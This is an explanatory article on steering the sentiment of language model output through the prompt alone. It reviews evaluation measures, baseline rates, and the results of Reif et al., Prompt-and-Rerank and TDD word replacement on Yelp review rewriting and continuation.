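# Steering the sentiment of language model output through the prompt alone

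## What sentiment steering by prompt is and how it is measured

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is, as judged by people or by a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories). Steering sentiment means making a language model's output more positive or more negative than it would otherwise be. A developer can do this by training the model further or by altering its internal calculations while it generates text. The method that takes the fewest resources is to change only the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts generating.

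### How a changed prompt changes the output

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software around it draws one token according to those probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, write the step as

$$P(X_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t)$$

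where $x_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$ and $z_t$ is a list of scores, one for each token. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, spell out where the scores come from. The model condenses the text so far into a vector $c$, it holds a fixed vector $e_v$ for each token $v$, and the score of $v$ is the dot product of the two. Rewording a prompt does nothing to the fixed vectors, which date from training. It moves $c$, and the probabilities move with it.

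The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Replacing the prompt $x$ with $x'$ can change every factor, so the distribution of outputs goes from $p(y \mid x)$ to $p(y \mid x')$. Here is a made-up example with a vocabulary of four words.

| Next word | After "The soup was" | After "Here is a glowing review. The soup was" |
|---|---|---|
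| delicious | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| cold | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| awful | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If "delicious" and "fine" count as positive, the chance of a positive word has risen from 50% to 75%. "Awful" still has a 10% chance, because a prompt changes the probabilities of words without ruling any out. "Delicious" and "awful" had equal scores before, but with the new prompt the score for "delicious" is higher by ln 5, or about 1.6. The shift can also build on itself, since each chosen word becomes part of the text used to predict the next one.

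### Prompts, tasks and models

One way to change a prompt is to put an instruction before the text. In a test from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), each question follows an instruction to answer "as if you are feeling" one of six emotions, such as joy or anger. A zero-shot prompt states the request without giving examples of the requested change. Style prompting, which asks for a rewrite in a named style such as "more positive", is zero-shot.

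A prompt can also include examples. A few-shot prompt gives several examples of the requested change, while augmented style prompting gives examples of other kinds of rewriting. The user can also edit the words of the text itself without adding an instruction. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*. They scored how much each word of a prompt contributes to the text generated next (its saliency) and replaced the top-scoring word with "positive" or "negative".

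Researchers test these changes on quite different tasks, all called "steering". Feng and colleagues, like Liu, Sap and colleagues before them, used continuation, in which the model receives the opening of a sentence from a web page and adds about 20 tokens. Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, used rewriting, in which the model must reverse the sentiment of a complete sentence from a Yelp review while keeping its subject. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, had the model write new text, answering questions with a requested quality such as high enthusiasm.

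A result on one of these tasks may not carry over to another. A continuation has no original to preserve, and a sentiment classifier will rate a cheerful one as positive even if it doesn't follow from the prompt. A rewrite has to keep the content of the original, so a cheerful sentence about something else is a failure. It is also not obvious how to apply word replacement to rewriting, because replacing a word in a review changes the text the model is supposed to rewrite.

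The type of model also matters. A base model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests. A base model treats an instruction as more text to continue, and the most likely continuation may not do what the instruction asks. Reif and colleagues, working with a 137-billion-parameter Google model, found that a request for a more positive rewrite could produce "Here are more writing tips and tricks". Their version tuned for dialogue failed differently, by chatting about the request. They attributed both failures to training data that contains few neat pairs of inputs and outputs.

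Several experiments compare prompting with activation steering, which changes a model's internal values while it generates text, usually by adding a fixed vector. This vector is often computed by subtracting the model's average internal values on negative texts from its average on positive texts. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes flipping the sentiment of Yelp sentences with a single vector of this kind.

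### What the measures count, and how they mislead

Most experiments report the share of outputs that a sentiment classifier labels positive or negative. For continuation, the usual classifier is DistilBERT, a small model trained on movie-review sentences; *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) and *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) both name it. It labels 91.3% of its test sentences correctly, according to its Hugging Face documentation page, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*. The same page reports that the classifier gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 if France is replaced with Afghanistan. A prompt that only changed which countries a model mentions could therefore appear to change the sentiment of its output.

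The labels are also crude. The classifier has no neutral category, so a sentence about opening hours must count as positive or negative. With a cut-off at 0.5, a text whose score rises from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as a success, while one that rises from 0.55 to 0.99 counts as no change. A method can also be fitted to the classifier that grades it. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* notes that two of the strongest competing methods had used the grading classifier during their own training. Prompting involves no training, but anyone who tries fifty wordings and keeps the one that the classifier scores highest is also fitting the prompt to the classifier, though to a milder degree.

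Human ratings are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive, so the samples are small. Liu, Sap and colleagues scored thousands of prompts automatically but gave human raters only 90, with three people choosing the better of two outputs each time. Scores also depend on the raters' instructions. Reif and colleagues told raters not to mark down added information or changes of meaning that the new style required, whereas some other studies forbid any addition, so "meaning preserved" scores are hard to compare across studies.

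Some researchers now use a large language model as the rater. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared such raters and older measures with human judgments of English sentiment rewriting. GPT-4's scores for whether the sentiment had changed had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The standard method of training a classifier and counting its labels reached 0.51. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.16 with graded scores, so a language model's rating means little unless readers know which model produced it.

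Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. It expresses how surprising a text is to a language model, often a larger one than the model that wrote it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but dull text can score low too. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, warns that a low value may also come from an unnatural sentence made of common words. Occasional extreme values can inflate the average, which is how Liu, Sap and colleagues explained one method's mean perplexity of 142, compared with 29 for unsteered GPT-2. Mukherjee and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between GPT-2 perplexity and human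 ratings of fluency. A small difference in perplexity between two prompts is therefore almost no evidence of a difference in fluency, though a very large one may still indicate gibberish.

The distinct n-gram score measures variety by dividing the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) in a text by the total number. "Good soup, good bread" has three different words out of four, so it scores 0.75. Adding "good wine" lowers the score to four out of six, or 0.67, even though the text has gained a new word. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) showed that the score generally falls as texts get longer, even when the words come from one unchanging distribution. It proposed dividing instead by the number of different words expected at that length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) corrects for length by ranking each text against others of the same length.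 Without such a correction, an instruction that makes a model wordier will seem to make it more repetitive.

Researchers also evaluate rewrites with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words an output shares with a reference text, usually a rewrite by a person. An output can score well even if it leaves the original sentence unchanged. Pang compared several trained systems on 1,000 Yelp sentences with a baseline that returned each sentence unchanged. The baseline had the highest BLEU, 31.4, but only 2.4% of its outputs had the target sentiment.

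BLEU can also give good rewrites low scores. In an example from Reif and colleagues, the source complains that a place called Joe's has got "worse and worse" since it changed hands, and the human reference just swaps in "better and better". Their model wrote a new sentence about excellent service and steady improvement under the new owner, which is a reasonable answer but shares almost no words with the reference. They also showed that BLEU is easy to raise. When they chose the candidate closest in wording to the source from sixteen outputs of a zero-shot prompt, BLEU rose from 28.6 to 61.5, while the share of outputs with the right sentiment fell from 69.7% to 31.4%. BLEU is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of sentiment, and even then it mostly measures how little the rewrite changed the source.

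### Reading a result against its baseline rate

The baseline rate is the share of outputs that have the target sentiment without steering. In the continuation tests, the experimenters set this rate through their choice of prompts. Liu, Sap and colleagues sampled 25 continuations from GPT-2 for each of 100,000 web prompts. They called a prompt "neutral" if 12 or 13 of the continuations were positive, and kept 5,000 of those. They called a prompt "negative" if all 25 were negative. For GPT-2 at least, a baseline near 50% on the neutral set therefore results from how the prompts were selected and doesn't measure how positive language models are in general.

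Suppose an instruction raises the share of positive outputs from 50% to 54%. With 100 outputs, the standard error of a share near one half is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point gain. An instruction with no effect would produce 54 or more positive outputs about one time in four. With 5,000 outputs, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the chance of a gain this large from an instruction with no effect is below one in a hundred million. If the baseline is also estimated from the same number of outputs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times larger, but 5,000 outputs are still enough to distinguish the gain from chance and 100 are not.

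The calculation assumes independent outputs. A hundred continuations of four prompts carry less information than one continuation of each of a hundred prompts. Such calculations also leave out variation between repeated runs of an experiment. Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Style Transfer for Texts*, found that scores for trained sentiment-rewriting systems changed considerably when they reran the same experiment, and urged researchers to report margins of error.

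An increase of 4 percentage points means one more positive output in every 25. That is still not a large effect, even when it is measured over many thousands of outputs.

The meaning of a success rate can also depend on the rate without steering. Han and colleagues told T5, a Google model trained to carry out tasks from prompts, to complete a sentence so that it had a positive sentiment. It did so for 68% of outputs on neutral prompts and 15% on negative ones. The unsteered rates on those prompts were 50% and 0%, so the gains were similar, at 18 and 15 points, though this comparison is rough because the unsteered figures are for GPT-2 and T5's own are missing. In rewriting, the source sentences start out with the wrong sentiment, so the baseline is close to zero, as Pang's 2.4% shows. A 55% success rate would be respectable there, but on neutral continuation prompts it would be a gain of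 only about 5 points.

### What would make steering reliable

Steering by prompt is reliable if it produces a large shift from the baseline, if the shift recurs across wordings, models, subjects and tasks, and if the rest of the text stays the same. A single good score can hide a failure on any of these conditions. Sensitivity to wording is the easiest to overlook, because published prompts have usually been chosen for working well. *SENSESHIFT* (2026), a study of replacing one sentence in a text, notes that slight changes to a prompt can alter the outcome, and its authors revised their prompts repeatedly to find the most accurate ones. This makes for a fair comparison between prompting and other methods, but the resulting score is close to a best case, and a user who tries the first wording that comes to mind should expect worse results. Prompts can also have side effects, which are changes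 in attributes that the prompt did not ask to change. For example, a summary that turns positive by dropping the bad news has the requested sentiment but is a worse summary.

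## Rewriting reviews with and without examples

Style prompting and augmented style prompting go back to experiments that Reif and colleagues ran in 2021. Earlier systems for changing a sentence's sentiment usually learned from a large collection of labelled reviews, and every new style required new data. Reif and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any style a user could describe. They had built a story editor with a free-text "rewrite as" box, and 30 members of a creative writing group typed 333 requests into it, such as making a passage "less diabolical" or making it about mining. There are no datasets for requests like these, but sentiment had a standard dataset and older systems to compare against, which made it a useful test case.

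### The three prompts

A base model only continues text, so the request has to look like a text whose natural continuation is the rewrite. For the made-up review "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us", the zero-shot prompt is:

```
Here is some text: {The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us.}.
Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive: {
```

The prompt ends with an opening brace. If the model continues the pattern, it produces a rewrite and then a closing brace, and a short program can extract the text between the braces. Reif and colleagues chose curly braces because they often enclose text in training data and rarely occur inside a review.

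The augmented prompt puts finished rewrites of other kinds in front of the same request. Here is a short version with invented examples:

```
Here is some text: {The dog crossed the yard.}.
Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more scary: {Something with too many teeth crossed the yard.}
Here is some text: {She closed the shop at six.}.
Here is a rewrite of the text, which is about the sea: {She closed the shop at six, when the tide came in.}
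Here is some text: {The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us.}.
Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive: {
```

The published prompt has seven such examples. One makes a visit to the doctor frightening, another is about clowns, and a third adds the word "snow". None asks for a more positive or more negative text. The seven examples stay the same for every style, and only the final request changes.

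A few-shot prompt looks much the same, except that all its examples show the requested change, such as a dirty room becoming spotless or a rude clerk becoming charming. This only works if the user knows the target style in advance and can write examples of it, and each new style needs its own set.

A model can pick up both the format and the task from the seven mixed examples. The format is to write one piece of text, close the brace and add no comment. The task is to keep roughly the same scene and change whatever the words after "which is" describe. The examples don't show what "positive" means in a restaurant review, so the model has to draw on its training for that. Reif and colleagues took the idea from Reynolds and McDonell, who had argued that prompting is more like locating a task the model has already learned than teaching it a new one, and that a good prompt mainly keeps the model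 away from known ways of failing.

Reif and colleagues called their methods "zero-shot" and "augmented zero-shot learning". Feng and colleagues called them "style prompting" and "augmented style prompting" in 2024, when they used both as baselines for steering GPT-2's continuations and neither had much effect. The term "augmented zero-shot" can mislead, since the prompt does contain examples and is zero-shot only in the sense that none of them is in the target style.

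### Results on Yelp reviews

Reif and colleagues tested Google's 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA in its base version and in a version tuned for dialogue. For the dialogue version, they recast the prompt as a conversation in which one speaker requests rewrites and the other supplies them. They also ran the augmented prompt on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. They used a sentiment classifier to check whether each rewrite had the target sentiment, and gave a score of zero to any answer with no valid text between braces. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are useful for comparing the prompts but offer little evidence of what language models can do today.

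| Model | Prompt | Outputs with target sentiment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, base | zero-shot | 69.7% | 28.6 |
| LaMDA, base | augmented | 79.6% | 16.1 |
| LaMDA, base | five-shot | 83.2% | 19.8 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | zero-shot | 59.1% | 17.6 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | augmented | 90.6% | 10.4 |
| LaMDA, dialogue | five-shot | 94.3% | 13.6 |
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | augmented | 31.5% | 39.0 |
| GPT-3 curie | augmented | 53.0% | 48.3 |
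| GPT-3 davinci (largest) | augmented | 74.1% | 43.8 |

Examples unrelated to sentiment raised the accuracy of LaMDA's dialogue version by 31.5 points. Replacing them with five examples of sentiment changes added only 3.7 points more, and 3.6 for the base version. Both versions could evidently make a review more positive without examples of that task, but a prompt with no examples didn't make it clear that only a rewrite should come next.

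A second experiment helps estimate how much of the gain came from format. Reif and colleagues had the dialogue model rewrite 50 sentences from a Reddit writing forum in six less usual styles, such as "more comic" and "include a metaphor", and had professional raters score the results. The share of invalid responses was 25.4% with the zero-shot prompt and 0.6% with the augmented prompt. If the same rates held for the Yelp reviews, the zero-shot prompt's 59.1% accuracy came from the 74.6% of outputs that were usable, a success rate of about 79% among those. Cutting the invalid outputs to 0.6% at that success rate would bring overall accuracy to about 79%, so roughly 20 of the 31.5 points would come from getting an answer that a program could read. The estimate is rough because the two experiments used different styles and source sentences, but it suggests that the zero-shot score badly understates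 what the model could do.

The raters scored the augmented rewrites in the six styles almost as highly as rewrites the researchers wrote by hand. In a similar test on sentiment and formality, they rated the augmented outputs about the same as human rewrites and the outputs of two trained systems. Each comparison used 50 sentences per style, which is enough to rule out a very large drop in quality but not a modest difference.

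GPT-3's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 74.1% between the smallest and largest versions with the same prompt. The smallest version also had a BLEU of 39.0, well above LaMDA's highest score. One would expect this combination of low accuracy and high BLEU from a model that often returns the source text with few changes. GPT-3 and LaMDA are hard to compare directly, though, because Reif and colleagues used different sampling methods. For GPT-3, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 60% of the probability, while for LaMDA they sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, which leaves more room for unusual wording.

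Trained systems were no more accurate on average, but the better ones stayed much closer to the human references. The most accurate, which translated sentences into another language and back, reached 90.5% accuracy but a BLEU of only 5.1. A system trained by reinforcement learning reached 85.9% with a BLEU of 55.1. Reif and colleagues conceded that where training data exists, a trained system will more reliably produce text that resembles it.

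### How the rewrites failed

Some of the unusable answers contained a good rewrite. For example, when asked to make "that is an ugly dress" more positive, the model might respond that "a good rewrite might be to say that the dress is pretty". A person could use this answer, but a program that looks for braces would record a failure, and a sentiment classifier given the whole response would score the comment along with the rewrite.

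Added facts are a more serious problem because the output looks fine. Reif and colleagues report that the models often invented content. In the study of six styles, the augmented rewrites were over 60% longer than their sources on average, though some of those styles, such as "more descriptive", invite extra detail. One user of the story editor asked for a more descriptive version of a phrase about a "southern perfume" and got one with honeysuckle, jasmine, tobacco and mesquite smoke. Invented detail may be welcome in fiction, but a restaurant review that gains a friendly waiter who was not in the original makes a false claim about the restaurant.

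The prompt itself may encourage this. One of its seven examples replaces the facts, turning a man ringing a bell outside a grocery store into a man with balloons outside a circus. The drop in the base model's BLEU from 28.6 to 16.1 when the examples are added fits this explanation. But BLEU also fell to 19.8 with five examples of sentiment changes, so the circus example cannot explain the whole drop, and Reif and colleagues did not test whether less drastic examples would produce fewer inventions. *From We to Me* (2026), a paper on changing the narrative of a text, attributes the inventions to the prompt naming a style without indicating which parts of the text should change.

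Keeping whichever of sixteen outputs is closest to the source in wording brings BLEU back up but lowers accuracy. For the dialogue model with the augmented prompt, BLEU rose from 10.4 to 40.6 and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 73.7%. That 17-point drop is much smaller than the base model's 38-point drop with the zero-shot prompt. Many of the closest outputs under the zero-shot prompt were presumably near-copies of the complaint, and the augmented prompt seems to have produced fewer.

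The last failure is a drift towards certain styles. As a control, Reif and colleagues ran the augmented prompt with "paraphrased" as the target style. Raters still judged many of these plain paraphrases to be "more melodramatic" or "more formal", so some of the model's apparent success at producing melodrama came from the way it rewrites any text. A paraphrase control serves the same purpose in rewriting as the baseline rate does in continuation. For sentiment, it would show how often a complaint turns cheerful when nobody asked for that. Few rewriting experiments include such a control, and leaving it out amounts to assuming that the baseline is close to zero. That is true of copying a sentence but need not be true of rephrasing it.

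### Choosing among several rewrites

Reif and colleagues believed that their method needed a very large model. Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022), in *Prompt-and-Rerank*, set out to do the same job with models that fit on a single graphics card, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to GPT-J with 6 billion. Their idea was to generate several rewrites from one prompt, score each of them and keep the best. They derived the score from the probability of a rewrite $\tilde{x}$ in the target style $s_2$, given a source text $x$ in the style $s_1$:

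$$p(\tilde{x} \mid x, s_1, s_2) \;\propto\; \underbrace{p(x, s_1 \mid \tilde{x}, s_2)}_{\text{similarity}} \; \underbrace{p(s_2 \mid \tilde{x})}_{\text{style}} \; \underbrace{p(\tilde{x})}_{\text{fluency}}$$

This is Bayes' rule with the constant left out. The source and the styles are the same for every candidate, so the conditional probability on the left is proportional to the joint probability of source, rewrite and styles. That joint probability is the product of the probability of the source given the rewrite, the probability that the rewrite has the target style, and the probability of the rewrite as a piece of English.

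No one can compute the three factors exactly, so Suzgun and colleagues approximated each one. For similarity, they used BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's internal representations of their words. For style, they gave RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, the sentence "The following text is ___" followed by the candidate, and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" in the blank. For fluency, they used the probability that GPT-2 Large assigns to the candidate.

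Here is how the first two factors work on the soup review, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Similarity | Style | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us. | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| What a wonderful place! | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| The soup was hot and the waiter looked after us. | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate that does very badly on one cannot make up for it on the other. The unchanged copy scores too low because it keeps the original sentiment, and the cheerful but generic sentence ranks below the one that still mentions soup.

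Including fluency in the reranking score lowered accuracy. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each additional token reduces it. If every token has a probability of about 0.1, a rewrite that is two tokens longer scores a hundred times lower, and no difference in similarity or style can make up for that. When GPT-J made reviews more negative, reranking with all three factors gave 79% accuracy, and leaving out fluency raised it to 87%. When it made reviews more positive, leaving out fluency raised accuracy from 55% to 65%. The published headline results leave fluency out. It would have been fairer to normalize for length, as perplexity does.

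Choosing among three outputs by similarity and style, rather than taking GPT-J's most probable output, raised accuracy from 81% to 87% for making reviews more negative and from 52% to 65% for making them more positive. When the researchers replaced RoBERTa's blank-filling with a classifier trained for the dataset, accuracy on negative rewrites rose to 95%. For these rewrites, at least one of the three outputs was therefore nearly always good enough to pass the grader, and the difficulty was in identifying it. The 95% is somewhat inflated, however, because the classifier used to choose the outputs was similar to the one used to grade them.

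Suzgun and colleagues describe their small models as on a par with systems many times larger, and their main comparison lists both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J at 87%. That figure covers only the change from positive to negative, while the figures beside it for the trained systems average both directions. Averaged the same way, GPT-2 XL scores about 80% and GPT-J 76%. The small models did well for their size, but they scored slightly lower than LaMDA, whose augmented rewrites reached 85% when Suzgun and colleagues cleaned up their punctuation and regraded them.

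### Copying by the smallest models

To detect copying, Suzgun and colleagues computed the BLEU overlap between each output and its source, which they call self-BLEU. A score of 100 means the output is identical to the source. The following results are for turning positive Yelp reviews negative, without reranking.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no examples | Self-BLEU, no examples | Accuracy, four examples | Self-BLEU, four examples |
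|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 36% | 19 | 8% | 75 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 65% | 20 | 49% | 34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 67% | 29 | 79% | 33 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 64% | 19 | 83% | 43 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 61% | 35 | 81% | 51 |

Four examples of the requested change improved the results of the three larger models and worsened those of the two smaller ones. GPT-2 Small fell from 36% to 8% while its overlap with the source quadrupled. In the examples, most of the words between the second pair of braces repeat those between the first. A model that picks up the repetition but not the one or two words that change will copy its input. Given a review that praised the staff of a place in the heart of the old town, GPT-2 Small returned the sentence word for word. With the same prompt, GPT-J wrote that "the staff is terrible and location is in the middle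 of nowhere".

GPT-J's self-BLEU of 51 is also high, but together with its 81% accuracy it indicates that the model kept most of the sentence and changed the words that carried the opinion.

The smallest models sometimes copied from the examples in the prompt instead of from the review they were asked to rewrite. One of the four examples in the Yelp prompt was about a shop's black tea and hot chocolate. When asked to make positive a review that called the service mediocre and the restaurant average, GPT-2 Small wrote "i love their black tea and hot chocolate selections!", and GPT-2 Medium also praised the tea. A sentiment classifier would presumably count both as successes. The similarity factor in the reranking score is meant to reject such outputs, but it only helps if another candidate is better.

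GPT-2 Small still performed poorly with reranking. Choosing among three outputs by similarity and style brought it to 14%, but adding the fluency factor brought it back down to 6%, with a self-BLEU of 85. A well-written review is already fluent, so a score that rewards both fluency and similarity strongly favors leaving it unchanged.

### Sensitivity to wording and punctuation

A user could ask for a happier review in many ways. Reif and colleagues tried four pairs of words or phrases in the augmented prompt, each with one for positive sentiment and one for negative, and left everything else unchanged.

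| Requested change | LaMDA, base | LaMDA, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| more positive / more negative | 76.3% | 90.5% |
| more cheerful / more miserable | 74.5% | 88.8% |
| more optimistic / more pessimistic | 69.7% | 85.8% |
| happier / sadder | 62.6% | 85.9% |

They called the results comparable, which is fair for the dialogue model, where the spread is under 5 points. The base model's spread is nearly 14 points, more than the 10 points it gained from the augmented prompt. On the 1,000 sentences of the usual Yelp test set, a 14-point gap is far too large to be chance. The wording in the first row scored 79.6% in the main experiment, and the difference between its two scores gives a rough idea of how much runs vary. One likely reason "happier" and "sadder" did poorly is that they describe how a person feels, whereas a review mostly judges a business. For example, a review of an excellent restaurant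 could be sad because the restaurant is about to close.

Suzgun and colleagues varied the frame of the request instead. The plain prompt of Reif and colleagues describes only the rewrite. A contrastive prompt describes the source as well:

```
Here is a text, which is negative: {The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us.}
Here is a rewrite of the text, which is positive: {
```

Suzgun and colleagues expected the contrast to make the task clearer. They also tried two prompts with a negation, one asking for a rewrite that is "not negative" and one describing the source as "not positive". With four examples and reranking, GPT-2 XL averaged 78.0% over both directions with the plain prompt and 79.5% with the contrastive one. Asking for "not negative" gave 66.5%. That score is a little harsh, because a neutral sentence would satisfy the request but count as a failure if the classifier labeled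 it negative. Describing the source as "not positive" gave 52.0%, although the description is accurate and the request is the same as in the contrastive prompt. They do not explain this result, but perhaps using the word "positive" in both halves of the prompt blurred the difference between them.

The benefit of contrast depended on the model, because telling a model that a complaint is negative helps only if it could not already identify the complaint as negative. Contrast added 10 points for GPT-2 Medium and between 5 and 7 for GPT-2 Large and two sizes of GPT-Neo, but only 1.5 for GPT-2 XL. GPT-J had no average gain, since it gained 3 points in one direction and lost 3 in the other.

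Suzgun and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how the prompt marked off the text. They tested ten markers, including curly braces, quotation marks and dashes. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL's average accuracy ranged from 49.5% with angle brackets to 60.5% with quotation marks, with curly braces at 59.5%. No marker was best for every model and dataset, but curly braces, square brackets, parentheses and quotation marks were consistently among the better ones. The researchers suggest that these commonly separate text in the essays, dialogues and code on which the models trained. Angle brackets are also common in code, but they usually enclose a tag there rather than a sentence, which may be why they did badly.

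An 11-point difference from punctuation is as large as many differences that papers report between methods. A comparison of two methods with one prompt each may therefore reflect the prompts rather than the methods. This risk is greatest with small base models, which take the least compute to test.

### The harder direction, and newer models

With four examples and reranking, six of the seven models that Suzgun and colleagues tested were better at making Yelp reviews negative than at making them positive. GPT-J, for example, scored 87% in the negative direction and 65% in the positive. The exception, GPT-2 Small, mostly copied its input and stayed below 20% in both directions. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the imbalance. Adding "not" is often enough to turn a compliment negative, while a complaint about slow service takes more thought to reverse. The web pages used to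 train the models may contain more shifts from praise to criticism than the reverse. Some of the dataset's labels and reference rewrites are also wrong. *From We to Me* counts the imbalance as a weakness of the reranking method, but GPT-J shows an even wider gap without reranking.

The imbalance is much smaller in a newer model. *Disentanglement or Entanglement, which is Better for TST* (徐, 鈴木 and 福本, March 2025) tested Meta's LLaMA 3.2 on the review datasets that Suzgun and colleagues had cleaned. A plain instruction with no examples made 78.2% of negative Yelp reviews positive and 81.4% of positive ones negative. On Amazon reviews, the corresponding figures were 74.4% and 70.6%, so the gap ran the other way. Each figure comes from 500 sentences, which is too few to rule out chance as the cause of either gap.

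LaMDA's dialogue version had scored 59.1% on Yelp without examples. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differ, but one would expect a model trained to follow requests to do better. That training shows the model many requests paired with proper answers, as the seven mixed examples did on a small scale within the prompt, so the model needs those examples less.

徐 and colleagues also tried to reduce invented content directly. Their prompt asked the model to identify which part of the sentence expressed the sentiment and which part did not depend on it, and then to rewrite the sentence while preserving the neutral part. The rewrites stayed closer to their source, with self-BLEU roughly doubling from 14 to 31 for positive rewrites and from 21 to 38 for negative ones. Sentiment accuracy fell modestly, by 2 points and 5 points respectively.

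A second two-step prompt had the model analyze the information in the sentence and then revise the whole sentence. The researchers ran both prompts on every review and had a larger model, LLaMA 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, score the two outputs for style, content and fluency from 0 to 100. As in Prompt-and-Rerank, they multiplied the three scores and kept the output with the higher product. A fluency rating on a fixed scale does not shrink with every extra word, so this version avoids the penalty on long rewrites. Accuracy was 82.2% for positive rewrites and 91.4% for negative ones. The 10-point gain over the plain instruction for negative rewrites is well beyond chance, but the 4-point gain for positive ones might not be. The method also needs a far more powerful model as the judge. Someone with access to that model would naturally use it for the rewriting too, but the researchers do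 not report how well that would work.

LLaMA 3.2 dates from 2024 and is small by current standards, so about 80% may not be the limit of what a plain instruction can achieve. Training for the task can still help when the request is more precise. In *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked for Yelp reviews at one of five star ratings. A Flan-T5 model they had trained for this came closer to the requested ratings than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did with a zero-shot prompt. Most of the Flan-T5 model's training examples were themselves rewrites by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers let GPT-4o-mini try up to ten times for each text and kept only a version that a classifier gave the requested rating.

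## Replacing one word of the prompt

Feng and colleagues set out to find which words of a prompt are responsible for what a model generates next. Their method, Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD), gives every word of a prompt a saliency score. They also used these scores to steer sentiment by changing one word of the prompt, without adding a request. Replacing the highest-scoring word with "positive" or "negative" moved the sentiment of GPT-2's output much further than style prompting or augmented style prompting did. They credit the scores for this result, but their control experiments suggest that it was mostly due to the inserted word.

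### How the scores work

A model like GPT-2 computes a vector at every position in the prompt, and the vector at position $i$ depends only on the words up to that point. (Strictly, these are tokens.) When generating text, the model needs the output layer, which turns a vector into word probabilities, only at the last position. TDD applies the output layer at every position:

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(M x_i)$$

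Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ in the model's final layer, and $M$ is the matrix of the output layer. The result $p_i$ is the model's prediction of what would come next if the prompt stopped after word $i$.

The next step is to choose a target word $t$ and an alternative word $a$, and to ask why the model prefers one to the other. After "Joel complains about those", for example, GPT-2 should prefer "drivers" to "driver", and the word responsible is "those". TDD measures the preference at each position as a gap between two probabilities, and a word's forward saliency is the change in the gap when that word arrives:

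$$r_i = p_i(t) - p_i(a), \qquad c_i^{\text{forward}} = r_i - r_{i-1}$$

The first word has no predecessor, so its score is simply $r_1$.

The forward version has a weakness, which Feng and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really". Suppose the target is "like" and the alternative is "hate". Neither is a plausible next word after "is" or "novel", so the gap at those positions says little about the opinion being expressed. The backward version avoids this by always predicting from the end of the prompt. It starts with the last word alone and adds the earlier words one at a time. If $p_{i:n}$ is the prediction when the model sees only words $i$ to $n$, then

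$$r'_i = p_{i:n}(t) - p_{i:n}(a), \qquad c_i^{\text{backward}} = r'_i - r'_{i+1}$$

and the last word's score is $r'_n$. The word "fantastic" now gets credit for what it changes after "I really". The bidirectional version, which Feng and colleagues used for steering, adds the forward and backward scores together.

This worked example uses the prompt "The rude waiter was also" and invented probabilities. The targets are a list of negative words and the alternatives are a list of positive words, so each probability is the total for all the words in one list.

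| Word | Negative / positive, reading up to this word | Gap | Forward score | Negative / positive at the end, reading from this word on | Gap | Backward score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 / 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.40 / 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| rude | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.39 / 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| waiter | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
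| was | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
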